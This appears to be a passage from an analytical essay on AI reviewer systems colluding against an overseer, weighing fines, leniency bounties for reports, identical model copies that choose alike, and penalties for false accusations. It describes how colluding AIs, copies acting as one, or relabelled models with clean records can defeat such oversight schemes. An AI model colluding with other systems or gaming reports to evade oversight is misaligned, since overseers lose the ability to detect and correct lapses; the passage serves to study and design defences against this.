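When people run a cartel, the authorities can fine the company and sometimes punish its managers. Idowu and colleagues point out that responsibility for collusion between AIs could fall on whoever built, adapted or deployed the model, or ran the platform where the agents met. This uncertainty matters less to an overseer that owns all the AIs, since it can deduct points without proving anyone's guilt. It matters more if the overseer buys reviewers from several companies, perhaps to get the variety that Drexler recommends. A contract could make each company pay for its model's leniency, but the companies would then argue over whose model had caused it.

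A fine also needs a way to influence the model. During training, the fine can be part of the reward. Idowu and colleagues report that when Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learners for charging more than the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. After training, a model can respond only to what it reads about the penalty, and the results with language models show that this response varies widely.

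Publicizing fines helps deter people, but it might backfire with language models. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models could learn to price collusively from published antitrust cases in their training data. This is still speculation, but it is a reason to check what a model learns from descriptions of collusion and its punishment.

Penalties based on an AI's record work only if the AI keeps the same identity. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy a model, change it slightly and release it as a new one with a clean record. Erasing memory ended the rule-breaking in Cahyono's experiment, but an AI that forgets its last penalty can't learn from it, so the overseer would have to keep the record and tell the AI about it.

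#### Copies that act as one

A race to confess works because each member of a cartel fears that another will get there first. Two copies of one model may confess at the same moment or not at all. In the earlier example of reviewers that share a model, leniency earned more on average once the copies made the same choice more than 71% of the time. With a bounty of b for a lone report, that figure becomes

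(5 + b)/(7 + b)

or 82% for b = 4. Copies that always make the same choice never produce a lone report, so no bounty of this kind can separate them. An overseer should therefore count them as one participant when it pays for reports.

#### False accusations

A reward for reporting lapses also encourages systems to report lapses that don't exist. With a bounty of 4, a lone report earns 6 points more than silence if the overseer accepts it. If the overseer rejects 20% of false reports, it must deduct at least 24 points for each rejected report to make false reporting unprofitable in a single round, because 0.2 × 24 = 0.8 × 6.

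The overseer imposes the same fine on honest reviewers when it mistakenly rejects a true report. If it rejects more than 20% of true reports, honest reporting also loses points on average. A larger fine cannot solve this, because it discourages true reports as well as false ones. The fine helps only if the overseer rejects false reports more often than true ones, which is hardest with subtle lapses, where it most needs the reviewers' help.
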